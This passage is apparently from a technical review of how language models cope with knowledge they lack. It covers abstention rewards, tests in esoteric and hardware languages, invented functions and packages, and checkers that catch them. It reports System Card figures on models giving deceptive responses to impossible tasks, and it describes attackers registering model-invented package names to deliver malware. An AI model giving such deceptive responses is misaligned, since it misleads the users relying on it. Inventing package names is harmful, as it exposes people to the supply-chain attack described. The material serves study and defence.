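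A signal tied to the whole question might be more useful than one tied to a name. In the 2-billion-parameter chat version of the first Gemma model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that was related to uncertainty and differed between right and wrong answers. Given one right and one wrong answer, it would identify the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A filter based on it would miss many fabrications and block many good answers.

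### Rewarding abstention

Developers can also use rewards to teach a model to abstain, without first labelling which facts it lacks. Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with a reward of 2 points for a correct answer and a penalty of 3 for a wrong one. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining carried the same penalty, but increasingly abstained when it carried none. With no penalty for abstaining, answering has a better expected score only above 60% confidence, by the same arithmetic as threshold scoring.

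*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) criticises rewards of this kind because they fix a single level of risk tolerance. The 60% rule, for example, would apply equally to a command that an engineer could check in seconds and to one that could destroy the board. Letting users set the threshold in the prompt would solve this, but an earlier method for doing so failed to produce distinct behaviour at different thresholds. The 2026 paper proposes a new training method for the same purpose.

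*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports some success with models that estimate their own confidence, tested on the BeyondAIME mathematics problems. With a confidence threshold of zero, the models answered everything and were about as accurate as a model trained with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards. As the threshold rose, their wrong answers decreased faster than those of the frontier models in the comparison. At 100% the wrong answers disappeared, but a model that always abstains would achieve the same result. Self-assessment is also easier in mathematics because a model can check its working, which it cannot do for an imperfectly recalled register address.

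Penalising errors can lead a model to abstain on every attempt at a question. All the attempts then earn the same reward, so the training algorithm has no difference in reward to learn from. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) is about this kind of collapse and how to repair it.

The quality of the grader also matters. For longer texts, Kang and colleagues used a reward model, a second model that estimates how factual an answer is, because checking every claim against sources was too slow. A reward model trained on text from GPT-3.5 scored answers about unfamiliar subjects far too high. They built another from a base model and trained it on that base model's own text, which was mostly wrong about unfamiliar subjects, so it learned to give such text low scores. In plot summaries of books and films, 45% of the stated facts were true after ordinary fine-tuning,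 54% after training with the first reward model and 80% with the second. In biographies, the figures were 47%, 53% and 64%. A grader trained without an instrument's manual would presumably also score plausible commands too high.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a commercial use of such rewards. OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting this. Some were coding tasks that lacked necessary network or hardware access. In others, the search tools returned errors, or something important was missing, such as the image the user was asking about. In one test, OpenAI removed every image from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. OpenAI's older o3 model gave responses classed as deceptive in 87% of cases, compared with 9% for gpt-5-thinking. The table lists this result with those of other tests from the same document.

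| Test | Failure | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart questions without the chart | Deceptive response | 87% | 9% |
| Browsing with broken tools | Deceptive response | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | Deceptive response | 47% | 17% |
| AbstentionBench, a set of unanswerable or poorly specified questions | No abstention where one was due | 56% | 47% |
| SimpleQA without web access | Wrong answer | 46% | 40% |

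The improvement was largest on the tests that most resemble the training tasks. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking abstained on only about 5% of questions and got 40% wrong. A likely reason is that the model can tell from the request that an image is missing, but not that it lacks a fact. OpenAI got gpt-5-thinking-mini to abstain more on such questions, but that smaller model also answered far fewer of them correctly.

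Longer answers improved much more. On open-ended questions without web access, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3. A model can leave a doubtful detail out of a long answer and still be useful, but it can't do this when the question is about a single command.

Later models do not necessarily ask for missing information more often. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), GPT-5.4 sought much less context than GPT-5.2 in a test of health conversations, and did worse on cases where information might be missing.

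Only the coding tasks in these tests are technical, and their obstacles were things like missing access, not an unfamiliar product. A question about the fictional power supply looks complete even when no manual is attached, so this kind of training may not help with it. An engineering team could try making the missing manual obvious by using a prompt template with a labelled section for it and an instruction to decline if that section is empty. The missing-image result suggests this might work, but the team would have to test it with questions about its own equipment.

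## Tests in unfamiliar programming languages

Some programming languages are almost absent from public code but have a complete specification and a free interpreter to run programs written in them. Researchers can give a model the same problem in Python and in one of these languages, and check both answers automatically. If the model solves the problem in Python but fails in the other language, the failure can't be due to not knowing the algorithm. These tests isolate the effect of training coverage better than most, but not completely, because rare languages are often also harder to write.

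### The same problems in Python and five rare languages

Sharma and Chopra released EsoLang-Bench in March 2026. It has 80 problems at four levels of difficulty, from adding two integers to classical algorithms such as finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. A program gets credit only if its output is exactly right on all six tests. The programs must be written in esoteric languages, which people design as puzzles or jokes and not for practical use. Python has 340 to over 60,000 times as many GitHub repositories as these languages.

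| Language | How a program works | Repositories | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Ordinary named variables and functions | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | Eight one-character commands move along a row of memory cells and change their values | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | Commands sit on a grid, and execution can run in four directions | 86 | 11.2% |
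| Unlambda | Functions act on other functions, without variables | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | The program is a play whose characters hold values and change them through dialogue | 11 | 2.5% |

The models were GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting (xhigh), o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5. Each prompt contained documentation for the language. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript, but no model solved any problem above the easiest level in the rare languages. GPT-5.4 had the best result in those languages, solving 9 of 80 problems in Befunge-98 after up to five rounds of corrections based on the interpreter's output. Allowing eight independent attempts per problem barely helped.

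Worked examples did not help much either. Putting three solved problems in the prompt raised scores on average by 0.8 percentage points according to the paper's text and by about 0.3 according to its results table. Either gain could be chance. The main text says the examples don't reveal any solutions, but the examples listed in an appendix are among the 80 problems. If the appendix is right, the small gain is surprising, because a model could have scored 3.75% by copying. Ignorance of the language also wouldn't explain why no model solved any Whitespace problem with three of the answers in its prompt.

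### Two kinds of failure

In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 usually wrote programs that could run. 15–20% of its attempts broke the rules of the language, while 35–60% ran to the end but gave the wrong output. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70–100% of its attempts failed before they could start. In its Shakespeare programs, for example, characters spoke before the play had introduced them.

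One model's first attempt at adding two integers in Brainfuck was `,>,[<+>-]<.`. Given the input `5 7`, the program should print 12. Instead, it prints `U` (ASCII 85), because it adds the ASCII codes of the `5` (53) and the space (32) and never reads the `7`.

| Commands | Effect | First cell | Second cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| `,` | Reads the character "5", whose code is 53 | 53 | 0 |
| `>,` | Moves right and reads the space, whose code is 32 | 53 | 32 |
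| `[<+>-]` | Moves the second cell's value into the first, one unit at a time | 85 | 0 |
| `<.` | Moves left and prints the character with code 85 | 85 | 0 |

Character 85 is a capital U. The loop adds correctly, but it adds character codes instead of numbers, and the program never reads the 7. Sharma and Chopra report the output as `<`, but this program can't produce that from this input. A correct program has to read each number digit by digit, handle minus signs and turn the sum back into digits, all without named variables.

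Sharma and Chopra attribute the two kinds of failure to how little public code each language has. In their account, a model doesn't learn the grammar when there is very little code, and learns the grammar but not how to express an algorithm when there is somewhat more. The repository counts fit this only loosely, since Whitespace has more repositories than Befunge-98 but far more programs that fail to start. Brainfuck also has hardly any grammar. Its interpreter ignores every character that isn't a command, so any text with matching square brackets is a valid program.

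### Agents that generate the code

A June 2026 follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra), gave very different results. The researchers tested six agents on the same problems in four of the five languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. Two of the three researchers also wrote EsoLang-Bench, so this isn't an independent check.

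Each agent worked through the 80 problems in order. It had a short language reference, could edit files and run programs without limit, and kept its files from one problem to the next. It could submit up to three programs per problem, and after each submission it was told only how many of the six hidden tests had passed. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Agent | Brainfuck | Befunge-98 | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Mean |
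|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 98.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 100 | 87.5 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.0 | 80.0 | 100 | 70.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.3 | 13.8 | 88.8 | 21.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 11.3 |

Two further sessions for each agent and language changed the count by at most two problems. The last row is less certain than the others because the configuration table gives the model's identifier as `kimi-k2-thinking`, which may be a different model.

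The same six models have published scores between 73.0% and 79.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the GitHub problems in SWE-bench. A company choosing a model for its in-house language would learn little from that benchmark.

The strongest agents usually wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code, a technique known as metaprogramming, although the prompt didn't suggest it. Someone writing Brainfuck by hand has to remember what every memory cell holds and which cell the program is on, but a Python program can keep track of both. If the sum is in cell 6 and the Brainfuck program is on cell 2, the Python call `clear("sum")` can output `>>>>[-]`, which moves four cells to the right and sets that cell to zero.

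Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand. The fourth problem was to add two integers, and its handwritten program of 1,884 characters failed. It then wrote a small Python library that generated a program of 24,500 characters, which passed all six tests. It kept using the library for later problems.

To test how much the Python generators mattered, Sharma and colleagues required the two best agents to write the target language directly. In Brainfuck, Opus 4.6 fell from 64 to 27 problems solved out of 80, and GPT-5.4 fell from 79 to 29. Python itself wasn't essential, since Opus 4.6 solved 63 problems with generators written in JavaScript and 55 with generators in Rust, while GPT-5.4 solved 77 and 79.

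The researchers enforced the ban on generators partly by taking away the agents' access to the shell. This also stopped the agents from running scripts to test many inputs at once or calculate the expected answers, and losing those uses may explain some of the drop.

### Advice and working code

Sharma and colleagues also tried to pass the technique on to weaker agents. One version of the prompt added several pages of advice based on Opus 4.6's successful work. The advice was to treat Python as a compiler, store numbers as separate decimal digits, and test zero, negative numbers and large values before submitting. Another version added working Python code to the same advice. The Brainfuck code could assign memory cells, do decimal arithmetic and print numbers, and the Befunge-98 code was a simulator for testing programs. Neither version contained solutions to the problems.

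| Agent and language | No help | Advice | Advice and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

They conclude that Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini mainly lacked the ability to build the tools, rather than the idea of building them. That seems right for Brainfuck, but the helper code also handles much of the hardest part of any problem that involves numbers, so Sonnet's jump from 12 to 64 partly reflects the quality of the library. Either way, for a team with a proprietary language, a tested helper library is likely to help a mid-range model more than a page of tips.

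Haiku 4.5 gained almost nothing from the library, and its scores stayed near zero in both languages whether it was allowed three test runs per problem or an unlimited number. Opus 4.6 improved in both languages as the limit rose, and Sonnet 4.6 improved only in Befunge-98.

### What the first scores measured

Both studies tested GPT-5.4 xhigh. Its score rose from 0% to 100% in Whitespace, and from at most 11.2% to at least 98.8% in the other three languages. Its training data presumably stayed the same, so scarce data can't fully explain the low scores in the first study.

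Output format probably explains much of the Whitespace result. Sharma and Chopra reproduce a typical failed answer from GPT-5.4, which begins with code-block markers and an English sentence, although the prompt asked for only spaces, tabs and line breaks. Their interpreter rejected it at the first visible character. Whitespace is supposed to ignore visible characters, as the paper notes elsewhere, but the spaces in the English sentence would still have counted as instructions. A model can therefore fail in this way however well it understands the language.

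A check confirmed that the models' text encoding can represent a correct Whitespace program exactly. This rules out an encoding fault, but a model could still make mistakes when typing a long run of invisible characters. The agents could avoid this by having a script write the characters to a file. Opus 4.6 built an 84-line script of this kind before attempting its first Whitespace problem.

Being able to run programs also helped, but it wasn't enough. In the first study, with five rounds of interpreter feedback, GPT-5.4 went from solving 2 problems to 5 in Brainfuck and from 2 to 9 in Befunge-98, but still solved none in Whitespace. In the second, it solved 29 Brainfuck problems even when it couldn't use generators. The difference between 5 and 29 could have come from more test runs, the files it kept from earlier problems, or the new language reference, and the two studies don't separate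 these causes. The Brainfuck reference included a warning that numbers arrive as character codes, which the program that printed U didn't account for.

The first study's documentation contained enough information to solve most of the problems, since one of the researchers used it to write correct programs for them. But that researcher could test each program with an interpreter, while the models in the basic condition had a single attempt. The study didn't measure how other programmers would do.

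The languages also differ greatly in difficulty. As an agent, Haiku 4.5 solved 65 problems in Whitespace and 4 in Brainfuck, although Brainfuck has about sixteen times as many repositories. Whitespace has built-in instructions for reading and printing whole numbers, whereas a Brainfuck program has to assemble them from characters. For Haiku, this convenience evidently mattered more than the difference in public code.

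Sharma and Chopra answer the objection that their languages are simply hard by arguing that models have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and remain accurate in less common mainstream languages such as Rust. The Olympiad result is weak evidence, because a model can be excellent at proofs and still lose track of which unnamed memory cell holds a particular value. Rust is a better comparison, but it is much easier to write than Brainfuck. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that a firm causal claim would need an invented language of matched difficulty, with controlled amounts of it in the training data.

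GPT-5.4 could overcome low training coverage of these languages when it had a short specification, an interpreter and enough time. Engineers working with a proprietary controller may not be able to provide these conditions, because the manual may leave out important behaviour and a wrong program may damage the machine instead of producing an error message.

### Familiar symbols with new meanings

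In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) separated familiarity from difficulty more directly by changing only the symbols of a small language resembling C. They put the language's grammar and formal rules in the prompt. The model had to predict whether a program would run successfully or stop with one of five errors, such as division by zero, and which rule any error broke.

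In one version of the test, familiar symbols swap meanings, so that `+` means subtraction and `*` means division. Another version replaces them with symbols that have no previous meaning in programming. The researchers rewrote the programs to match, so each program still did the same thing. The table shows the accuracy of the three strongest models on short programs written by people, averaged over two ways of writing the rules. Random guessing would score about 18%.

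| Model | Usual symbols | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 98.5% | 74% | 93% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 99% | 78.5% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 98% | 79.5% | 70% |

Both changes require the model to follow the rules in the prompt, but the first two models lost far more accuracy when the symbols already had another meaning, which seems to have interfered. Qwen2.5-Coder and most of the weaker models had more trouble with the new symbols, and may depend on recognisable symbols to follow a program at all. Across all the models, the median drop was 19 points for swapped meanings and 32 for new symbols.

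Division by zero is very easy to miss in the swapped version because it looks like a harmless multiplication, such as `3045 * 0`. Marinov and colleagues report that models detected this error less often than they did without the swap. It occurs in a sixth of the programs, so missing it every time would lower a model's score by about 17 points, which is most of the drop seen in the strongest models. The other four errors look the same in both versions.

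Longer programs were harder. On computer-generated programs with a median length of 786 lines, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B scored about 90% with the usual symbols, 58% when the symbols' meanings were swapped and 63% when the symbols were replaced with new ones.

The `VOLT:PROT` command on the fictional power supply similarly has a standard name but a non-standard meaning. The swapped-symbol results suggest that a model could interpret its number in the usual way even with the correct manual page in the prompt. Marinov and colleagues tested only open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and larger models may follow unusual rules more reliably. Still, an engineer who pastes in a manual should check any setting whose name is used in a non-standard way.

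### Verilog and less common hardware languages

Engineers also use rare languages for practical work. Hardware description languages specify digital circuits, and Verilog is the most common one in public code. In *From Natural Language to Silicon* (March 2026), Fu, Wang and colleagues compared Verilog with five alternatives. They gave three models the same 202 circuit descriptions and simulated the resulting designs. If a design failed, a model had up to two rounds to repair it. The table shows how many designs passed after any repairs.

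| Language | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | GPT-5.4 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verilog | 177 | 167 | 173 | 85% |
| VHDL | 132 | 142 | 100 | 62% |
| Chisel | 105 | 103 | 114 | 53% |
| Bluespec | 109 | 126 | 87 | 53% |
| PyMTL3 | 93 | 54 | 112 | 43% |
| C | 20 | 6 | 7 | 5% |

Fu and colleagues report higher percentages for most of the alternative languages because they leave out designs that never reached simulation. They give 85.4% for Claude in Chisel, but it produced working designs for only 105 of the 202 tasks, or 52%. This affects their main conclusion, that the choice of language matters more than the choice of model. By their percentages, the models typically differ by a factor of less than 1.25 within any language except C, but across all tasks, GPT-5.4 produced twice as many working PyMTL3 designs as Gemini. Still, all three models did much better in Verilog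 than in any other language, and the gap was wider for circuits whose output depends on earlier inputs, such as counters.

Training coverage is a plausible reason for Verilog's lead, but the comparison favours Verilog in other ways. The tasks come from two public Verilog benchmarks that include reference solutions, which the models may have seen in training. The researchers adapted the task descriptions for the other languages largely by automatic substitution. A compiler then had to translate each design in those languages into Verilog, and this step can rename a circuit's connections so that they no longer match the test. The repair rounds also took place in Verilog. The researchers did not measure how much of each language was in the training data. They describe Bluespec training data as scarce, yet Bluespec tied with Chisel at 322 working designs.

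C is the clearest case of a low score with a cause other than unfamiliarity with the language. It is one of the most common programming languages, and the models wrote valid C for nearly every task. A high-level synthesis tool, which turns C into a circuit, converted almost all of it. But the tool adds its own start and finish signals, which the tests were not written to handle. Fu and colleagues therefore attribute the low score to this mismatch rather than to the models' ability to write C.

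## Invented functions, parameters and packages

Invented functions, parameters and packages are easier to count than most other fabrications because a program can detect them by checking whether they exist, without understanding the surrounding code.

### Kinds of invented interface

A library is a collection of ready-made code that programmers usually download as a package from a public registry. A model can invent a whole package, a function or a single parameter.

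| Invention | Example | What is wrong | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent package | `apt-get install python3-anthropic-cli` | There is no such package | The registry's list of names |
| Missing function in a real library | `pandas.read_jsonl("data.jsonl")` | pandas has `read_json` but not `read_jsonl` | The library's list of functions |
| Wrong parameter | `json.loads(s, ignore_comments=True)` | `loads` doesn't accept this option | The parameters of each function |
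| Misdescribed type | `np.random.choice([(3, 3), (3, 4)])` | The function needs a simple list, not a list of pairs | An exact description of the data each parameter accepts |

The first three examples come from *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of fabrication in conversations, and the fourth is adapted from Miranda-Pena and colleagues. Each is close to something real. For instance, pandas can read the file in the second example, but with `read_json` and `lines=True`.

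Whether a function exists can depend on the version of the library. *LibEvoBench* (2026) classes a call as anachronistic if the function exists in another version, and as unknown if it exists in none of the versions examined. An anachronistic call suggests that the model learned from old code, and it may work with an older version of the library. Miranda-Pena and colleagues list `tf.Session()` as an imaginary feature, although it was the normal way to run a calculation in the first version of the machine learning library TensorFlow.

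Some packages have one name in the package registry and another in code. For example, `opencv-python` is imported as `cv2`, so a checker that looks up `cv2` in the registry could report a correct line as an invention. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, therefore added a step to their detector that matches the two names.

### Familiar and unfamiliar functions

Models get far more calls wrong when the function belongs to a company's own code than when it belongs to a third-party library. *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, May 2025) reports a preliminary study of an internal Huawei project, using 200 code snippets, half with calls to third-party libraries and half with calls to functions defined in the project. Four small models (CodeLlama 7B and 13B, and DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and 6.7B) got an average of 12.75% of the library calls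 and 85.25% of the project calls wrong. These figures include misuse of real functions, so the share of invented names was probably lower.

In one public Java project, the method `setReact` stores whether a simulated character will react to an event. Java programmers usually pair a `set` method with a `get` method, so CodeLlama 7B wrote `getReact()`. The real method is `willReact()`. The model had seen similar code from the project, but not the file that defines the method. `OUTP ON` on the fictional power supply is the same kind of mistake, because it is a reasonable guess for most products but wrong for this one.

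The 85.25% is a weak measure of the models' skill, because a developer who hadn't seen the project's code couldn't have known the name `willReact` either. Listing the valid functions in the prompt makes the test fairer, and the models still got 44% of the project calls wrong on average. Chen and colleagues did not test people on the same task, but a programmer with that list would presumably do much better.

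GPT-4o had similar trouble with rare public interfaces for cloud services. Jain and colleagues tested each call against a dummy function with the same parameters as the real one, and counted the call as valid if the dummy accepted it. This test catches missing or invented parameters, but a call with the right parameters and absurd values could still pass.

HalluHard has more recent figures. Fan and colleagues held 200 coding conversations with each model, in Python, R, Scala and Elixir, and collected three answers per conversation. The table shows the share of answers with at least one invented package, import, function or parameter.

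| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 36.8% | Not tested |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 50.3% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 74.6% | Not tested |

Web search halved GPT-5.2's invention rate. Opus 4.5's rate rose slightly with search, but the increase could be chance. Inventions were more common in function calls than in imports or installation commands. Fan and colleagues suggest that training coverage is the reason, since function names recur often online, while details of how a function behaves usually appear only in full source texts.

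These rates are probably higher than in ordinary programming. One question calls for five Scala libraries that implement a particular networking protocol, and a model that can name only two real ones may well invent the rest. Long answers are also more likely to contain an invention. The grader was itself a language model, GPT-5-mini with web search, and may have wrongly counted some obscure but real functions as inventions. *RubberDuckBench* (2026), however, found invented project or library details in 58.3% of answers on average, though it tested each model on only 15 questions.

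There seem to be no published figures on how often current models invent functions, parameters or packages when working with private code. The Huawei figures are the closest, but they come from models that were small and old when the study appeared. To test newer models, researchers usually use public libraries released after the models' training data ends. These are a reasonable substitute for code the models haven't seen, but they often follow the naming conventions of well-known libraries, which old in-house code may not.

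### Invented packages

The best evidence on whether newer models invent less comes from package names. Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) ran the same prompts on five newer models in April 2026.

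| Model | Invented share of package mentions |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% |

The best of these is no better than GPT-4 Turbo, which had a rate of 3.59% in the earlier study. DeepSeek, the only open model in the new comparison, now does about as well as the commercial ones. Churilov did not test smaller open models, so they may still lag behind the commercial ones. GPT-5.4-mini ran with minimal reasoning and returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts, so its figure is hard to compare with the others.

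The first versions of Churilov's paper reported higher rates of invented packages because they relied on package lists from 2025 and counted correct imports like `cv2` as inventions. The November 2026 version checks every name against the live registries, and still counts a name as invented if the package was created after the model's answer. These corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

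These rates depend heavily on the prompts. When the questions came from Stack Overflow, a programming forum, 2.3–3.1% of package mentions were invented, compared with 4.8–5.4% when a language model wrote the questions. The forum questions may resemble the training data more closely, and some may be in it. In tests of models that run on a user's own computer, Raj and Sahu found rates of 0–10% on routine tasks and 40–73% on prompts designed to provoke inventions. A vendor's claim of a low invention rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which prompts were used.

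Different models often invent the same package names. All five models in Churilov's study had 104 invented names in common, and 54 of these differ from a real package name by one character. Asking a second model to confirm a package name is therefore a weaker check than looking it up in the registry.

When a model invents a package name, an attacker can register that name and run malicious code on the computer of anyone who installs the package on the model's advice. Churilov found that people had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months, at least one of them with malware.

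### When documentation helps and when it hurts

Looking up a function's parameters is the obvious remedy, and for a single call it works well. With the right parameter list in the prompt, even the small StarCoder2-3B wrote valid calls for most of the cloud interfaces. Larger tasks benefit less. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To See is Not to Master*, tested models on two recent Python libraries that were unlikely to be in their training data. They gave each model a description of every function it needed, which also removed any chance of retrieving the wrong page. DeepSeek-V3's pass@1 rose only from 30.0% to 39.0% on one library's 187 problems, and from 27.2% to 37.9% on the other's 169. (The scores without documentation aren't zero because a model can sometimes solve a problem without using the library.)

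Models can misuse a library's functions even when they have its documentation. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B called `where` with only a condition, although the documentation listed a condition and two values. In another case, it skipped a conversion that the documentation called for. Zhang and colleagues got larger gains by training models on automatically generated examples of the library in use, 14 to 32 percentage points over models with no documentation. These examples need careful filtering. When DeepSeek-V3 wrote 200 of them with the full documentation in its prompt, 46% produced obvious errors when run, often because they called nonexistent functions or misused real ones.

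In practice, a search program has to find the right page and sometimes finds the wrong one. Jain and colleagues tested this with a search that found the right page half the time. The table shows GPT-4o's valid calls.

| How often the interface appears in public code | No documentation | Always one page | A page only when in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 times | 93.7% | 54.6% | 94.2% |
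| 11–100 times | 78.7% | 53.3% | 82.0% |
| Up to 10 times | 38.6% | 47.9% | 55.4% |

Always adding a page helped GPT-4o with rare interfaces, where it did poorly without one, but greatly hurt its performance on common interfaces it already knew. In the last column, the system added a page only if the name in the model's first attempt was missing from an index of real interfaces, or if the model had given any part of that name a probability below 80%. With GPT-4o, the system added a page for 3% of the common interfaces and 51% of the rare ones.

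Both conditions were useful. In tests on StarCoder2-3B, 36% of calls to rare interfaces were valid when the system used only the index check, compared with 46% when it always added a page. The index check missed cases where the model chose a real interface that did something else, or used the right one incorrectly. These are 2024 models, and newer ones may be better at ignoring an irrelevant page. A team can easily test this by putting the wrong page in the prompt.

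Documentation can also contradict what the model learned. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 older models by giving them information about 270 changes to Python libraries and asking for code that used the new version. With a short note about the change, 74.6% of the programs used the new or changed function at least in part, and 42.6% of those ran, or about a third of all the programs. With full documentation, 66.4% of the programs that adopted the change ran. Prompts that made the models reason or review their own code added about 11 points.

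Familiarity with older functions explains only some of the models' failures to take up changes. Among the programs that did not take up the change, 16.4% used the old function, while 42.1% simply left out the required one. In addition, 97 of the 270 changes were entirely new functions, with no older version for the models to use instead.

Researchers do not seem to have tested the reverse case, in which a model remembers the right version and the prompt contains the manual for another. Jain and colleagues' results suggest that the wrong manual would do harm, especially for familiar products. It may be harder to notice than an irrelevant page, because nearly everything in it is correct. An engineer working with a test instrument can avoid the problem by sending the standard query `*IDN?`, which returns the model and firmware version, before choosing a manual.

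### What a checker can catch

In April 2026, Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested how many invented library features static analysis, which examines code without running it, can find. They used two common Python checkers, Mypy and Pyright, and a set of grammar rules generated from the libraries' documentation. The test programs came from six models, most of them old, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. The tools flagged between 14% and 85% of the programs with invented features, depending on the model and the set of tasks.

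The higher figures overstate the tools' performance, because a tool can flag a faulty program for an unrelated reason. The researchers therefore inspected 600 failures by hand, 200 from each set of tasks. The table shows the results for Mypy and Pyright together.

| Set of tasks | Flagged | Flagged for the right reason | Detectable in principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 (data science) | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
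| ODEX (short requests, many libraries) | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| BigCodeBench (longer tasks, many libraries) | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

The last column is the researchers' estimated upper limit for any static checker, and current tools are far below it. Python is difficult to check because a variable's type can change while a program runs, and many libraries describe their parameters loosely. For instance, the checkers missed the `np.random.choice` error because the library's type description omits the requirement that the list be simple. In a language with strict types, such as Rust, the compiler would reject most calls to missing functions and many wrong types before the program ran.

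No static checker can catch some failures, because whether a calculation works may depend on the data, such as a column that mixes numbers and text. In ODEX and BigCodeBench, more than a third of the apparent inventions came from requests that did not specify the input or output clearly. It seems unfair to call these fabrications, so Miranda-Pena and colleagues' figure of 8.1–40% of responses containing fabrications is probably too high.

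False alarms are also common. Only 34% of the GPT-4 BigCodeBench programs that Pyright flagged had an error. An engineer who sees about two false alarms for every real one may soon start to ignore the warnings.

Another approach is to prevent the model from writing an invalid name. Chen and colleagues' system lists the functions available at each point in a project and, as the model writes a name, blocks any continuation that doesn't lead to one of them. On 109 samples from Huawei's internal projects, it reduced the share of wrong calls by 59% on average for two of the company's models. The system can only ensure that the name exists, so in the Java example, a model that had already written `get` might be forced to finish with `getCurrentActivity`, a real method that has nothing to do with reactions.

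Miranda-Pena and colleagues asked a model for a stem plot, a chart that draws a line to each data point, with the lines running horizontally. The model first wrote `plt.stem(x, y, use_line_collection=True)`, but the library did not accept the `use_line_collection` parameter. When the researchers used a grammar to limit the model to valid parameters, it chose several for line and marker styles. The code was then valid, but nothing in it made the lines horizontal.

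Their repair experiment suggests that this is common. After o3-mini tried to fix GPT-4's failed data science programs using Pyright's messages, the share of all programs that ran rose from 76.8% to 82.1%, but the share that gave correct results rose only from 47.7% to 48.7%. Most of the programs that the repairs got running gave wrong answers without an error message.

The protection command for the fictional power supply, `VOLT:PROT 13`, would pass any of these checks because the command and the value are legal. To find the mistake, an engineer has to test what the supply does, for example by disconnecting the circuit board and setting the output to 14 volts. If the protection worked as intended, it would trip at 13 volts, but this supply would keep running at 14.

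## What repeated sampling can and cannot repair in hardware design

Repeated sampling means asking a model for many answers and keeping one that passes a check. This improves results if the model is right at least occasionally and the check reliably separates right answers from wrong ones. If the model lacks a fact it needs, extra attempts mostly produce extra wrong answers. Circuit design suits experiments on repeated sampling because software can simulate and grade thousands of designs automatically.

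Verilog looks somewhat like C but describes parts that all operate at once. In most circuits, a clock signal ticks regularly and stored values change together at each tick. If a Verilog block runs `a <= b;` and `b <= a;` at every tick, both lines read the values from before the tick, so the circuit swaps `a` and `b`. A Python programmer might instead expect both to end up with the old value of `b`.

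A design usually goes through three checks. A parser checks the code's syntax. Synthesis software then checks that the code describes a circuit someone could build, for instance that two parts don't drive the same wire, and translates it into logic gates. Finally, a test bench feeds inputs to a simulation of the design and compares the outputs with the expected ones.

### Failures that another attempt avoids

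*How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) tested 17 models on the 156 small design problems in the VerilogEval benchmark. Each model had ten independent attempts per problem, without tools or feedback. The researchers sorted the failures into four levels.

| Level | Where the attempt fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | At the parser | A missing semicolon and a missing `end` |
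| Semantic | At synthesis | A stored output that the code doesn't declare as a register |
| Solvable functional | At the test bench, but another attempt at the problem passes | A counter for 0 to 9 that reaches 10 before it resets |
| Unsolvable functional | At the test bench, and no attempt at the problem passes | A shift register whose feedback combines the wrong bits |

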